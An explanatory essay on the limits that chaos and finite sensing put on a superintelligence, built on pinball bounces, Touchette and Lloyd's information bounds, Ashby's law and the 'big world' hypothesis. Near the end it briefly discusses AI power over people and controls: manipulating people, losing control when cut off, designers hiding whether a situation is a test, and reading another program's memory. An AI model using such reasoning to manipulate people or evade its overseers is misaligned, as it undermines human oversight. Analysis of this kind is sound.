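An AI system that knew every law of nature would still have to find out where things are. A poker player, for example, can learn the complete rules in ten minutes, but an opponent's two cards could be any of 1,225 pairs from the 50 cards the player can't see. The rules don't determine which pair it is, so the player has to watch how the opponent bets.

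In many physical systems, unlike in poker, a tiny uncertainty about the present soon grows by itself into a large uncertainty about the future, even when the rules are simple and fully known.

### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, worked out an example from pinball. A ball rolls without friction on a flat table and bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The player controls only the launch and wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

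Suppose two balls travel towards the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it where its surface faces in slightly different directions, and these directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. A bounce doubles the difference, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two. By the time the balls reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

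2L/R × d = 5d

Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five again. If the balls start one atom's width apart, they separate like this:

| Bounces | Distance between the balls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces, the distance between the balls is larger than a disk's radius, so one ball may hit the middle of a disk that the other misses. A player who knows the starting position only to within an atom's width can't tell whether the ball will hit or miss.

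Thinking harder doesn't help the player predict the ball's path, because the player lacks the later digits of its starting position. Unlike Rule 30, pinball is easy to compute, since each bounce is a simple geometry problem that a cheap computer can solve to thousands of decimal places. But two paths whose starting positions differ only in those later digits both obey the rules, so the player can't use the rules to tell which one the ball is on.

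Better measurement extends the forecast, but not by much. A player who can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it by the fourth bounce. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, postpones this only to the twelfth bounce. Forecasting 100 bounces would require knowing the starting position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres.

Heninger is too pessimistic in treating an atom's width as a limit set by quantum mechanics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object's position and velocity can both be fixed, but it allows more precision for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the limit is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is precise enough to forecast about 22 bounces. Heninger's argument still holds, since no amount of intelligence would extend the forecast to 100.

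### From pinball to superintelligence

A system is *chaotic* if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to challenge the assumption that enough intelligence would bring practically unlimited power. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and so was uncertain of nothing. Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power and memory but still obeys the laws of physics. It would have to rely on instruments of finite precision and on theories that people have tested only under certain conditions. Heat, quantum effects and outside influences would add more uncertainty.

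They give two reasons why a superintelligence might not do much better than people at some task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well, like detailed long-range weather forecasting. Beyond about ten days, they write, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year.

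The statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted even when its exact future state can't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting such statistics. But in some chaotic systems, the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

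Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks behave chaotically in some conditions. According to them, it is still partly unknown whether the whole brain also amplifies tiny uncertainties. If it does, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond. Even then, the protection would be weak, because manipulators don't need exact predictions. A swindler can send the same email to a million people, or talk to one person and adjust the story as they react.

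### Getting by without a forecast

Good pinball players rarely need to predict a long series of bounces. Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. He sees this as evidence that skill is limited, because players have to avoid the chaotic part of the table. Critics reply that it shows the opposite, since players can score very highly without predicting the chaotic part. Someone who cared only about the score could also guide the ball with a magnet, or open the machine and change the number on the display.

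Even in the chaotic part, frequent small corrections can replace a long forecast. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to within 1 mm after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to about 5 mm by the next bounce, when the player would correct it again. With an ordinary camera, the player could keep the ball on course for 100 bounces. Experimental fusion reactors similarly hold extremely hot gas in place, with control systems that keep adjusting the magnets around it.

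Some unstable systems can even be kept stable without measuring them. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays up if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. People can also often choose a plan that works whatever happens. Nobody can forecast a hurricane's path a year ahead, but a town can still avoid building houses on the most exposed stretch of coast.

The argument from chaos also proves too much if it is used to say that AI can't go far beyond human ability, because people live in the same chaotic world and have still learned to fly to the Moon. To show that AI can't do much better, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth using, and nobody has shown that.

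A narrower claim still holds despite these replies. No AI system can carry out a plan that depends on an exact long-range forecast of a chaotic system it can't influence. An AI that relies on corrections instead needs sensors, a way to act and continuing contact, and it loses control if someone cuts the connection.

Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If someone chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die in secret, no player, however intelligent, will predict their choice more than a third of the time. But engineers in Japan have built a robot hand that wins by using a high-speed camera to watch the opponent's hand and reacting too quickly for a person to notice the delay. Its advantage comes from faster sensing and movement, not from understanding the opponent better.

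### What a bit of information can do

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much sensing can add to control. They measure uncertainty about a system's state X by its *entropy*, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of state x, and the sum runs over all the states. If a ball is equally likely to be in any of four slots, its entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-no questions are enough to find it. If it is certain to be in a particular slot, its entropy is 0.

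A controller is whatever chooses the action. In *open-loop* control it acts without checking the state, as a driver does when pulling the handbrake. In *closed-loop* control, or feedback, it uses a sensor first. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_closed is the reduction in the system's entropy with feedback, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without sensing. I(X; C) is the information the controller gathers, measured by how much its setting C reveals about the state X. So each bit of information can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd specify that ΔH_open must be the largest reduction possible from any starting probabilities, because a sensor reading changes the probabilities the controller works with.

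Suppose the four slots form a ring, and the controller can move the ball 0, 1, 2 or 3 places round it. Without a sensor, the ball is still equally likely to be in any slot after each move, so ΔH_open is 0. A one-bit sensor detects only whether the ball is in slots 1–2 or slots 3–4. If the ball is in slots 3–4, the controller moves it two places. The ball then always ends up in slot 1 or 2, so its entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. With a two-bit sensor that identifies the exact slot, the controller can bring the ball to slot 1 every time.

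A faulty sensor provides less information. If there are two slots and the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies about 0.53 bits. The controller then puts the ball in the wrong slot one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

Now suppose the controller can tip the ball into a funnel that leads to slot 1. This removes both bits of uncertainty without any sensing. Knowing the rules can help an agent find such funnels, and the shaken pendulum is one, but where there is no funnel the agent has to sense the state.

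In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows at every step, so a controller needs a steady supply of information to keep it from growing. For the pinball, it needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simpler chaotic system, in which a number x between 0 and 1 changes at each step to r × x × (1 − x). With r at 3.7825, x jumps about irregularly. From step 50 to step 150, their controller made small, well-timed adjustments to r that kept x close to a target of about 0.74. The irregular jumps returned as soon as they switched it off. In theory, holding x near this target requires about 0.6 bits of information per step, and the controller came close to that limit when its only sensing error was rounding.

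The basic bound covers one action, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes similar results for repeated actions. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) uses related ideas to reduce drag in turbulent flow along a wall, even though turbulence is chaotic.

The bound limits how precisely an agent can control a system, but even slight control can have large effects. For example, one bit is enough to choose which of two wires to cut on a bomb. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, because a controller could reliably put the ball in the wrong slot.

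### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had published a related limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety concerns how many different responses a controller has. Suppose the controller of the four-slot ring can only leave the ball where it is or move it two places. Even if it knows exactly where the ball starts, it can't bring all four starting positions to slot 1. The best it can do is bring them to two slots. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then

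number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Touchette and Lloyd's bound is consistent with this law. A controller with k settings can hold at most log₂ k bits of information about the state, so a controller with two settings can use at most one bit of feedback, however good its sensor is. A loan-screening system that can only approve or reject has two possible responses to each application, even if it has complete information about the applicant. A chatbot can give an enormous number of different responses.

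### A world larger than the agent

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every possible action. An agent that is part of its environment can't do this in any straightforward way, because an exact model would have to include the whole agent.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for worlds that follow the same local rule everywhere and can run any program. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These are the world's only rules. A pattern of cells could in principle work as an agent, but its capacity could not exceed the number of cells it contains, and it would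 see the rest of the grid only through its inputs.

Predicting a cell one step ahead requires the state of a 3-by-3 square, and predicting it 100 steps ahead can require a square of 201 by 201, or 40,401 cells. An agent made of 1,000 cells could know the rules perfectly and still be unable to store that square, unless the square had a simple pattern. Something just outside the agent's view could also reach it at any moment.

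Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, call a similar idea the *big world hypothesis*. In an article about a talk by Javed, Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, says that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which can't even represent the best way to act. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. No mind can hold a full copy of everyone it deals with, so it must rely on rough approximations. Sutton concludes that an agent should keep learning so that its approximations suit the part of the world it is in.

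Sutton and Javed also argue that any simulation people write is tiny compared with the real world. They have a commercial interest in this view, because they have founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience. When their interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real driving and fixing it. The example supports both sides, because people had to supply information from outside the simulation but didn't have to specify the whole world to make it useful for driving.

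Not every agent has to keep learning. A perfect tic-tac-toe player, for example, has nothing more to learn about the game. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only for a particular goal they call interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex yet predictable from the agent's past. The agent in their experiment observed only its own actions. Even so, a standard type of deep network could not keep adapting, while a simpler linear one could.

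In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher Pei Wang makes these limits part of the definition of intelligence, which he describes as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A program that looks up the perfect move in a table of every tic-tac-toe position would not count as intelligent, because it never has to adapt. In the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang discusses an objection from people who equate intelligence with finding the best solution and see a lack of knowledge or resources as an obstacle to intelligence rather than part of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

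Neither definition settles how far an AI system could outrun people. A system may have too little knowledge and computing power to act perfectly but still have far more of both than its designers.

### The designers' own limits

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a small agent in a much bigger world can't store all the information that world contains. The same is true of the agent's designers, who can't forecast 100 bounces of a pinball either. Limits on sensing therefore restrict what an AI system can do, but they don't stop it from doing better than people. If two traders know the same rules and one gets the price a second earlier, that trader can win without being able to forecast next year's market.

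More sensors and better instruments raise these limits by an amount that depends on the system. Heninger and Johnson note that the returns are only logarithmic in chaotic systems, so each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same small amount. In poker, by contrast, seeing the opponent's cards once can decide the hand.

Designers can use the same instruments, and they can decide which ones a system gets. They may also know things the system can't observe, such as whether a situation is real or a test. But a system that talks to millions of people receives more information than its designers have time to read, even if they keep every record.

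In software, it is unusually easy to learn the state as well as the rules. An AI system with enough access could pause another program and read its entire memory, as the makers of tool-assisted speedruns do with games, whereas a meteorologist can't stop the atmosphere to measure every part of it. The AI system could then compute exactly what the program would do next, as long as nothing outside interfered.
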